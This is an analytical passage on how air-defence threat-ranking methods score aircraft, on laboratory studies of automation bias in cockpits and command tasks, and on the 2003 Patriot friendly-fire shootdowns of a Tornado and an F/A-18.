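where Tⱼₖ is the threat from aircraft j to asset k and the priorities Vₖ add up to 1. Suppose the fuel depot has a priority of 0.5, the airfield 0.3 and the harbour 0.2. An aircraft flying straight at the harbour scores 0.9 there and 0.1 for each of the others, for a total of 0.26. Another aircraft scores 0.3 for all three and so totals 0.30. The vague threat to everything outranks the definite threat to the harbour. To see the definite threat, an officer would have to look at the separate scores, which the proposed system also stores.

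### Scoring without the best cues

Many ships and batteries cannot measure the cues that officers value most. Çöçelli and Arkın (2017), in *A Category Based Threat Evaluation Model Using Platform Kinematics Data*, designed a method for small naval vessels that have no IFF, no equipment to detect radar emissions, and no radar that measures altitude. The method uses only a track's position, speed and course, and whether it is in the air or on the surface, so none of the six critical cues is available directly.

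For aircraft, the method scores speed, distance, heading, manoeuvres, closest point of approach and time to arrival. For surface vessels, it replaces manoeuvres with changes of speed, and treats slowing down as more suspicious than speeding up. The weights also differ, and distance counts for more with surface vessels. The method ranks aircraft and vessels in separate lists, which avoids a doubtful comparison between them but leaves the officer to decide whether the top-ranked aircraft matters more than the top-ranked vessel.

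Like ILLIAC's score, the result can show which aircraft could arrive first but is much weaker evidence of which one is hostile.

### If-then rules and fuzzy sets

In a weighted sum, low altitude adds the same amount to the threat score for every aircraft. An officer might find low altitude alarming in a fast jet far out at sea but normal in an airliner that has just taken off. If-then rules can capture such combinations of cues.

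Ordinary rules need sharp boundaries. If "close" means within 50 kilometres, an aircraft's threat may jump as it moves from 51 kilometres to 49. Fuzzy sets remove the jump by letting a description be partly true. In an invented example, an aircraft is fully "close" up to 30 kilometres and not close at all beyond 60, with a steady change in between. At 45 kilometres it is "close" to degree 0.5 and at "medium" range to degree 0.5. Suppose its speed is "fast" to degree 0.8 and "medium" to degree 0.2. Four rules then apply at once, and multiplying the degrees gives the strength of each:

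| Range and speed | Strength | Threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close and fast | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | High (0.9) |
| Medium and fast | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | Medium (0.5) |
| Close and medium | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | Medium (0.5) |
| Medium and medium | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | Low (0.1) |

The final score is the average of the threat values, weighted by strength:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.62.

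*Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (Das, 2014) uses rules of this kind for air defence. The inputs are range, speed, altitude, angle of attack, type of target and intent. One rule assigns a low threat to a slow, distant, high-flying and less lethal target on reconnaissance or surveillance. Another assigns a high threat to a fast, close, low-flying and very lethal target on a strike or interdiction mission. There are 1,215 possible rules, too many to write and check comfortably by hand, so Das writes a smaller set and has the software interpolate between them.

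Intent is one of the inputs, but determining it, such as whether an aircraft is on a strike mission, is the hardest part of threat evaluation. Das's system classifies intent partly by a "conflict level" that users set between 0 for peace and 1 for full-scale war. This is a sensible way to include something like a base rate, since hostile aircraft are more common in war. But a commander who overestimates the danger of the situation can raise the apparent threat of many tracks at once, and may then take the crowded list as confirmation.

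### Weights from pairwise comparisons

People find it hard to give a cue an exact weight, such as 0.54 for urgency. In the analytic hierarchy process, developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, they instead compare two cues at a time, usually on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance).

Suppose an officer judges urgency to be 2 times as important as course and 3 times as important as lethality, and course to be 2 times as important as lethality. One way to get the weights is to take the geometric mean of each cue's comparisons, including its comparison with itself, which is 1:

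urgency: (1 × 2 × 3)^⅓ = 1.82
course: (½ × 1 × 2)^⅓ = 1.00
lethality: (⅓ × ½ × 1)^⅓ = 0.55

Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. With these weights, track A scores 0.69 and track B scores 0.67. If the officer rates urgency and course as equally important, without changing the other two answers, A falls to 0.64 and B rises to 0.71. The method makes it easier to express a judgement, but a small change to one answer can still reverse the ranking.

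The process also checks the officer's answers for consistency. If urgency is twice as important as course, and course is twice as important as lethality, then urgency should be four times as important as lethality, but the officer said three. A consistency index measures how far the answers are from being fully consistent. It can expose careless answers, but an officer with perfectly consistent opinions may still be wrong about which cues matter.

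Sahni and Das (2026), in *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*, apply the process to the same six inputs as Das's rules, which takes 15 comparisons. In their comparisons, altitude is the most important cue and intent is third. In their final ranking, however, angle of attack has the largest weight, at 0.38, and intent has the smallest, at less than 0.01, so intent hardly affects the result. They do not explain the difference, though they mention estimating weights from data that the fuzzy rules produced, which may account for it.

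### Ranking by distance from an ideal case

The final ranking in that paper uses TOPSIS, short for "technique for order preference by similarity to ideal solution". Here the "ideal" is the most threatening case imaginable from the tracks present. It combines the highest weighted score that any track has on each cue, and the opposite case combines the lowest. TOPSIS calculates each track's distance D⁺ from the most threatening case and D⁻ from the least threatening one. Its closeness to the most threatening case is

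G = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻),

and the track with the highest G comes first.

Take tracks A and B again, with the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that put B narrowly ahead. Their scores already share a scale, so the usual first step of normalising them can be left out. The weighted scores are 0.45, 0.12 and 0.10 for A, and 0.25, 0.27 and 0.16 for B. The most threatening case is therefore 0.45, 0.27 and 0.16, and the least threatening is 0.25, 0.12 and 0.10. For A,

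D⁺ = √(0² + 0.15² + 0.06²) = 0.16
D⁻ = √(0.20² + 0² + 0²) = 0.20

which gives G = 0.55. For B the two distances change places and G = 0.45. TOPSIS puts A first, although the scores and weights are the same as before. Because it squares the differences, A's single large advantage in urgency counts for more than B's two smaller ones.

The order of two tracks can also depend on a third that is less threatening than either. A heavily armed aircraft C that is flying away but could turn back might score 0.5 for urgency, 0 for course and 1 for lethality. C ranks last, but adding it changes both the most and the least threatening cases. A's closeness becomes 0.56 and B's 0.58, so an officer watching the list would see B replace A in first place. A weighted sum with fixed scales does not have this fault.

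Sahni and Das rank nine types of target with TOPSIS. They also print the threat label that their fuzzy rules give to an example of each type:

| Target | Rule label | Closeness | TOPSIS rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tactical ballistic missile | Medium | 0.617 | 1 |
| Bomber | High | 0.406 | 2 |
| Cruise missile | Medium | 0.403 | 3 |
| Group of fighters | High | 0.400 | 4 |
| Group of bombers | High | 0.397 | 5 |
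| Other | Low | 0.379 | 6 |
| Electronic attack aircraft | Medium | 0.362 | 7 |
| Fighter | High | 0.322 | 8 |
| Airborne radar aircraft | Low | 0.309 | 9 |

The two halves of the method disagree about the fighter in the example, which is close, fast, flying low and on a strike mission. The rules label it a high threat, but TOPSIS ranks it eighth, below an "other" target on surveillance that the rules label a low threat. TOPSIS ranks the ballistic missile first, which may well be right, although the rules label it a medium threat. The scores for ranks 2 to 5 are less than 0.01 apart, so a slight change in the weights could probably reorder them.

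### Where the weights come from and how researchers test the rankings

The weights in the methods described so far come from the cues officers look at, experts' comparisons of cues, or a designer's judgment, which the designer then adjusts. Çöçelli and Arkın started from earlier studies of naval officers and changed the weights after seeing how the method performed in trials.

Threat criteria can also be weighted by how often researchers use them. Taşdemir and Atan (2026), in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, found 38 criteria in 56 studies and weighted 26 of them this way. Distance got a weight of 0.133 and speed 0.130, while the IFF reply got 0.046 and intent 0.022. The officers in the US Navy studies had ranked IFF second and left distance and speed out of their top six. Researchers may favour distance and speed partly because radar supplies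 them and they are easy to use in a formula, so their popularity is weak evidence that they identify attackers.

Asking more experts does not settle the matter either. Taşdemir and Atan asked 38 experts in what order they would engage 20 types of target if all appeared at once, and the answers varied widely. Averaging such answers gives a stable list, but experts may disagree because they are defending different places against different enemies, in which case the average may suit none of them.

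Liebhaber and Feher made the most direct comparison with experienced officers by running their algorithm on tracks that 17 officers had rated. The algorithm's ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the officers' ratings, so the two sets shared about half their variation. The algorithm also stayed within the range of disagreement among the officers. This is encouraging, but the reported significance level (p = 0.022) would fit a comparison of only about ten data points, and the officers' ratings came from the same series of studies that had shaped the model.

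Agreement with officers is also a limited test because an algorithm that copies their ratings closely may copy their errors too. Officers in the Navy's own simulations clung to first impressions, and Hutchins and colleagues cite a study in which experienced anti-air personnel favoured evidence that confirmed what they already believed. Roux and van Vuuren nevertheless advise developers not to try to outperform the operator, and say that a system must confirm what operators think if it is to sell. Officers are more likely to accept such an aid and can follow its reasoning, but its agreement gives them little new reason to think they are right.

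Simulation could provide a harder test because the experimenter knows which aircraft are hostile, but most published tests are easier. Das reports that the system ranks a fast, very lethal group of aircraft nearby above a slower missile far away, as its rules were written to do. In the same scenario, A-10 attack aircraft fly at two and a half times the speed of sound, though real A-10s are subsonic. Das also explained the system's reasoning to users, who found it logical, but reports no measure of whether it improved their decisions. Sahni and Das call their method's agreement with the fuzzy rules satisfactory but give no figure.

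None of these papers tests its ranking against real tracks that were later identified. Such a test would show how often a hostile aircraft reached the top of the list and how often an airliner did. Attacks are rare and the records are often secret, as are the inner workings of the systems in service, according to Roux and van Vuuren. Armed forces may therefore have run better tests than those they let researchers publish.

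## How laboratories found and measured automation bias, 1990s to 2016

Accurate threat rankings help only if officers use them, but a wrong ranking does the most harm when officers have stopped checking anything else. Psychologists first measured this habit of not checking other information in aircraft cockpits, where computers did much of the monitoring by 1990.

In 1992 Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist working with NASA, ran a flight simulation with two colleagues in which crews had to decide which of two engines to shut down. The automatic monitoring pointed to one engine and the ordinary instruments to the other. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 75% of crews with a checklist that sensed the engines' condition shut an engine down, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist.

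Mosier and the social psychologist Linda Skitka called this tendency automation bias. Experiments can usually detect it only when the computer is wrong, because it does no visible harm otherwise.

### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the field's vocabulary in 1997. They used "misuse" to mean relying on automation too much and "disuse" to mean neglecting it. "Abuse" meant designers and managers automating whatever they could and leaving the rest to the operator, who may then misuse or disuse the automation.

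They blamed much disuse on false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore the base rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 tracks in 1,000 are hostile, and that an alarm sounds for all 5 and for 4% of the harmless ones. About 40 of the 45 alarms would be false, and an operator who kept hearing them may well stop responding. With a stricter setting, the alarm might sound for only 4 of the hostile tracks and 5 of the harmless ones. The operator would have more reason to believe each alarm, but there would be no alarm for one hostile track, and an operator who had come to depend on the alarm would probably miss it.

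### The 1999 experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a decision aid with people who did the same job without one. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events. If a student did not respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

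Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It did not announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map could not.

Students who had the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions 65% of the time. Only one student never did so, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

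In the abstract of the published paper, Skitka and colleagues wrote that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the twelve events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events the group with the aid did better, as the figures in Skitka's report to NASA show:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
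| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 follows from the totals. Nothing was misleading the unaided group on those events.)

The aided group gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 ordinary events, but about 6 fewer on the twelve events where the aid failed. Its overall advantage would disappear if a mistake on those twelve did 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake elsewhere. A student who obeyed every prompt and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, and the aided group scored less than one point higher. If the aided group had kept its gains on the ordinary events and matched the unaided group on the other twelve, it would have scored about 95.

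The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It was 94% reliable in announcing events, and their estimates averaged 81%. Those who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, although this may only mean that people who caught its failures remembered more of them.

### Airline pilots

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already found similar lapses in 1998 among 25 airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. The pilots missed about 55% of the events in which the automation failed silently, for instance by not carrying out a change of altitude. This suggests that students' lapses on a simplified task may not be due only to caring too little to check.

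During the flight, the warning system also gave a false warning of an engine fire. Before the session, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, none of which appeared. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

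Many of the pilots also remembered seeing signs that had not been there. Some of the crew of *Vincennes* had also recalled a descent that the ship's tapes contradict. A person who acted on a single cue may later sincerely report that several cues agreed, so an inquiry that relies on operators' accounts of what they checked is likely to underestimate automation bias.

A cockpit has two pilots and a warship's operations room has many more people, any of whom might catch a colleague's mistake. Skitka tested this with 144 students, with half the crews made up of one person and half of two. The pairs missed about as many unannounced events and followed about as many wrong instructions as the people working alone. Across all crews, the averages were 1.85 of six events missed and 3.25 of six wrong instructions followed. The design made the second student a poor safeguard, because that student also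 had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which represented a co-pilot's other duties. But real watch teams are busy too, as the one on *Vincennes* was.

### Combat identification

Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues at Cameron University in Oklahoma studied the question using a military task. In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), 91 students looked at 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at all three levels.

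The following year the group reported almost the opposite. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), which covered nearly 275 students, found that people tended to rely on themselves even when the aid was better. The procedure explains much of the difference. In the earlier study, students had the aid's opinion available as they judged each slide. In the later one, they judged many slides and then chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count towards a reward. The same person can follow an aid on individual judgments but decline to let its decisions determine a reward. People later faced a similar choice between forecasts in the algorithm aversion experiments.

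A third paper, *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), adds a reason. Students first assumed that the aid was trustworthy, but lost confidence in even a good aid after seeing it err. When the experimenters explained why it might err, trust and reliance recovered, even when they were unwarranted.

*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) studied an infantry device similar to identification friend or foe. A soldier points it at a person, and it shows "unknown" if no friendly transponder responds. In the simulation, 67% of the targets marked "unknown" were hostile in one condition and 80% in another. Half of the 24 participants knew the percentage.

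How far a soldier should rely on such a signal can be calculated. At 67% reliability, the odds that an "unknown" figure is hostile are 2 to 1, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. If shooting a friend and failing to shoot an enemy were equally bad, a soldier should shoot unless the figure's appearance favoured "not hostile" by more than those odds. Most soldiers would consider shooting a friend worse and want stronger evidence, but they should still be readier to shoot at 80% than at 67%. In the experiment, people who knew the device's reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than people who had to work it out from experience. People's reliance on the device was correlated with their trust in it, but not with their estimates of its reliability.

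### Command and control

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, came closest to testing a ranked list. Eighteen participants chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target, under time pressure and while doing a second task. Sometimes the software only organised information about the possible pairings. In three other conditions it also recommended what to do, and these conditions differed in how much choice they left the participant. The automation was right 80% of the time for part of the experiment and 60% for the rest.

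Correct automation made people faster, but incorrect automation made them less accurate. When the 80% reliable version was wrong, accuracy fell further for people who had received a recommendation than for people who had received organised information. With the 60% version, both kinds of support reduced accuracy. The task and time limit were the same in each condition, so the recommendation itself did part of the harm. People who had to draw their own conclusion from the data were better placed to notice an error. However, the sample was only eighteen people, and they were not commanders.

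The engineer and former navy pilot Mary Cummings extended the concern to weapons in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that once people have accepted a computer's solution as correct, they tend not to look for evidence against it, and that this gets worse when time is short. She therefore advised against high levels of automation in command and control, where conditions keep changing and no aid can be perfectly reliable. Her argument is strong, but a shortage of time is also the main reason for having the aid. Someone with ten seconds to decide may do worse with no recommendation than with a doubtful one. Rovira's experiment adds a further option, since software can save time by organising the data without recommending a decision.

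### Why people follow wrong advice

Skitka told Aviation Today that the errors came partly from a wish to save effort, since scanning the gauges seems a waste if the computer is nearly always right. She and her colleagues also drew on research on groups, which found that people work less hard when they share a task. When watching for brief flashes on a screen, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. A person may treat the computer as a teammate in the same way and leave the watching to it. The 1999 students' answers fit this account. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more events (0.44). But they answered after the flights, so they may have been describing what they had noticed themselves doing.

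Another proposal is that people defer to computers as authorities because they believe the machine is cleverer than they are. If so, they should side with the computer even when they can plainly see contrary evidence. Skitka tested this with written scenarios in which 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft with one engine on fire. The computer told them to shut down engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

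Students averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). They mostly went with whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. One cluster of students favoured the computer and another the gauges, but there was no general tendency to defer to the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow wrong advice have usually failed to look at the other evidence, rather than looked at it and dismissed it.

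Two more scenarios showed a preference for action that the flight experiments could not reveal. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. Either the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges looked normal, or the gauges showed overheating while the computer reported no fault. Students leaned towards the computer in the first case (0.36) and towards the gauges in the second (−0.38), so they favoured shutdown in both. The preference was stronger if doing nothing might release radioactivity. A scenario about a car with suspected engine trouble gave a similar result if it was safe to pull over.

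In the flight simulator, the wrong advice had always been to act, so some of what looked like obedience to a computer may have been a preference for action. The distinction matters in air defence, where an "engage" recommendation is also advice to act, and waiting may lead to a hit on the ship. To separate the two, an experimenter would need an aid that sometimes makes the opposite error and ranks an attacker as the lowest threat. If people followed that advice just as readily, a preference for action could not be the reason.

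In the scenarios, people saw both sources and had no other task. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a more demanding task, a simulated life-support system in which an aid diagnosed faults. They recorded which data people opened before accepting a diagnosis. Some people who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked only part of the evidence, as Skitka would have predicted. Others had opened all the data they needed, but a few of them had apparently discounted what they saw, and the rest seemed to have looked at the contradictory reading without taking it in.

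That last group is troubling because it suggests that requiring a check may not solve the problem. It also fits *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, in which Parasuraman and Manzey give attention a central role. On their view, a person can look at a gauge without paying attention to it. If an officer opened a track's altitude history and saw only what the ranking had led them to expect, the system's log would still show that they had checked it.

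### Why a reliable aid's errors are hard to catch

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people fly a simulator while automation monitored the engines. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others, with the same average. People in the constant group caught about a third of the automation's failures, compared with about four-fifths in the variable group. Nearly everyone did well when monitoring the engines was their only task, so the lapse required both constant reliability and competing work.

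A good record is also weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose an operator has checked an aid 50 times and found it right every time. An aid that fails 6% of the time would produce such a run with a probability of

0.94⁵⁰ = 0.045,

or about 1 in 22. Fifty perfect results are therefore just about compatible with an aid that fails once in every 17 cases. Meanwhile each check has cost some effort and turned up nothing, and the operator has had no practice in recognising what a failure looks like.

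A better aid can still reduce accidents even if its operator becomes less watchful. If one aid is wrong on 10 tracks in 100 and its operator catches 7 of the errors, three get through. If a better aid is wrong on only 2 in 100, but its operator has relaxed and catches neither, two get through. The better aid makes 8 fewer errors, but only one fewer gets through, because the operator would have caught most of those 8 anyway. If the two remaining errors fall on unusual tracks, such as an airliner far off its normal route, they may also be the most harmful.

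A single failure that people notice sharply reduces their trust in an aid. Manzey and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail changed people's behaviour more than seeing it work. Trust built over months can therefore collapse within hours, which means people trusted a mediocre aid too much before the failure or trust a good one too little after it.

Automated advice is harder to check when people are busy and when the check itself is complicated. An operator can read a gauge at a glance, but testing whether a track's intent score is right may mean reconstructing how the software combined several cues. In *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2016), the review on which Kahn and colleagues later drew, Lyell and Coiera pointed to cases in which people with a single task followed wrong advice, mainly when verifying it was complicated. Many researchers had believed that automation bias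 appeared only when people were handling several tasks. An operator using a threat list in a crowded sky has both a heavy workload and advice that is hard to verify.

### When not checking is rational

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected that a sensible person will skip some checks if they take a lot of effort and seldom find anything. They argued that a missed failure does not show complacency, since even a person who divides their attention perfectly among several instruments will sometimes be looking at the wrong one. A person is complacent only if they look less often than the best possible strategy would require.

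The reasoning can be put as a rule. Let e be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal it, L the loss from acting on wrong advice and c the cost of checking. A check pays when

e × d × L > c.

In an invented example, the top-ranked track is wrongly labelled 1 time in 50, and looking at its history would expose half of those errors. Checking is then worthwhile if it does less than a hundredth of the harm of a wrong shot. A five-second look at a possible airliner easily meets that test, but a three-minute inquiry with a missile on its way does not. An operator who skips the inquiry has made no error of judgement, even if the shot turns out to be a disaster.

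Dzindolet's 2001 finding is open to this objection, because anyone who sensibly follows a 90% reliable aid on every slide will show some misuse and no disuse. The evidence of bias would be stronger if people followed the 60% aid about as readily as the 90% one, even though they could have done better alone.

The 1999 experiment gives stronger evidence of automation bias. Of the 94 prompts that students received, 6 were wrong, and the gauges and map would have exposed every one of them. Checking a prompt was therefore worthwhile unless the effort outweighed about 6% of the loss from a wrong press. The students may have had almost nothing to lose from a mistake, but skipping checks did not measurably help them with the joystick task. The group with the aid tracked the target no better than the group without it and reported just as much effort. The unaided students had watched the gauges throughout,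 so there was time to look.

The pilots' response to the false engine fire is harder to judge by the numbers, because a real fire is so dangerous that shutting down a healthy engine might be a reasonable precaution. But by the standard they themselves endorsed in writing an hour or so later, they should have looked for a second sign of fire.

An experiment can distinguish bias from sensible reliance if it combines several features, but no early study had them all. Participants need access to contrary evidence and must know how good it is. A group without the aid should face the same events, to show that the evidence is usable in the time available. The equipment should record what participants look at, and the experimenter should vary the aid's reliability and how much effort checking takes between sessions. People who rely on the aid rationally will check more when it gets worse or the stakes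 rise, whereas people who have merely stopped looking will carry on as before. Wang and colleagues varied the aid's reliability and calculated how behaviour ought to respond, while Manzey and colleagues recorded what people opened.

McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* took the comparison with an ideal user furthest. People made a simple yes-or-no judgement with help from an aid that also reported how certain it was. McCarley compared their accuracy with what they would have achieved by combining the two opinions using methods that ranged from mathematically perfect to very crude. Their accuracy was close to that of the crude methods, mainly because they disregarded good advice. Laboratories also found much obedience to machine advice. McCarley's participants had one picture to look at and their own opinion about it, whereas the students in the flight simulator often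 had no opinion because they had not looked. People appear to underweight advice that contradicts their own opinion and to rely too heavily on advice they receive before forming one.

### What later reviews changed

Studies outside aviation have found the same basic effect. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in a systematic review also titled *Automation Bias*, pooled medical studies and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. This increase is much smaller than the gap between 3% and 41% in the flight simulator, perhaps because clinicians reading a scan have at least looked at it.

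Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published since 2015, most of them on AI. They confirmed some of the older findings but thought that too much trust and too little attention did not fully explain the bias. How much people knew about AI, how expert they were in the task and how hard the advice was to verify all affected it, and these factors interacted. They also found that explanations from the system often made users more willing to accept it without making their decisions more accurate, as Dzindolet's 2003 results with students had hinted.

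Very few of the founding experiments used military personnel. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues have since given the same task to West Point cadets.

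## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. A Patriot radar also locked on to a third jet, whose pilot fired on the radar. With Patriot, the computer supplied the wrong label and people acted on it. This is closer to what laboratories had studied than the *Vincennes* case, in which the crew mislabelled the target themselves.

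### What the computer did and what it left to the crew

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two people run the engagement. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army handbook, the system classifies each track by identity and by type, such as aircraft or missile. The computer in the van ranks the threats and can order a launcher to fire at a track once it is classified as hostile. Two more operators oversee the batteries through data links from the battalion's control centre.

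In 2003 the type of target that the computer assigned to a track mattered more than the track's threat rank. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, the Patriot batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The crews therefore had no reason to fire at a friendly jet unless the computer misidentified it as a missile, the kind of target they were there to destroy.

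The crew's control over firing depended on which of Patriot's two modes was in use. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, describes both. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These correspond to the consensual and monitored modes on Endsley's scale. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

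One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and a track's type is easier to mistake. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. The U.S. Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) told crews to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode and warned that operators would have very little time to decide.

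Hawley accepts that people cannot run a ballistic missile engagement step by step, but he objects that automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence the computer's reasoning. In practice, they could do little more than let the computer proceed or stop it.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The target was a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq, and it had just begun its descent to base. The Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet and killed both men on board.

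The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which named eight contributory factors. One was the software's rule for recognising anti-radiation missiles. The rule was based on the many types in use around the world, so it was very broad, and a jet descending towards its base could satisfy it. The board thought the rule should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

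IFF failed in both the battery and the aircraft. All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, and a reply to one would have prevented the shot. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during its mission, although ground crew had tested its IFF before take-off. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The airmen therefore did not know they needed to follow the procedure for returning without IFF. The board also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a factor, but loading them would not have saved this aircraft if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

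The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The U.S. Army manual had warned that the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft rises sharply in defensive operations, especially if an enemy has hit command posts, and the missing equipment had a similar effect on this battery.

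The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on recognising threats in general and did not prepare them for Iraq's weapons or for false alarms. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds for the same decision. The two figures may be counted from different moments, such as when the symbol first appeared and the last point at which a shot would still work. The difference affects how much could be expected of the crew. In a minute they might have radioed the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds they could have done little more than read the screen.

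The American and British governments published their findings on the same day in May 2004. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and its officials attributed the mistake to the Tornado's transponder. The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the shootdown had several causes, including the transponder, the broad classification rule and the rules of engagement.

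### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Tornado's crew had died the day before because a computer mistook their aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

*Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003) quotes a *Washington Post* report that the battery had apparently prepared to fire at the jet. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to intervene. But this claim comes from a short item on a military news site and needs better support. The Defense Science Board's summary does not mention it.

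The Board records that the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". The pilot therefore had much the same problem as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. He had a warning that a threat was aimed at him, little time, and no reliable way to find out whose it was.

Pilots had reason to be nervous about Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that several aircrews had to manoeuvre hard, drop chaff to confuse the radar and call controllers to get a battery to break its lock. In his last e-mail home, Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, described the dangers of flying over Iraq. According to UPI (2003), avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns.

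### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. Hawley believes commanders wanted another check before anything fired. The computers stayed in automatic mode, but they could not launch a missile until someone readied a launcher.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know what mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

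Investigators later attributed the false ballistic missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor was a new type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. With no missile there, it homed in on White's F/A-18, which was returning to its aircraft carrier, and killed him.

Under the standby rule, the launchers' status had replaced the operator's consent, but the controls still treated "ready" as permission to fire. The director trusted a false track, as people with automation bias do. But the fatal mistake was misunderstanding what an order would trigger, and a more sceptical director could have made it too while trying to gain time.

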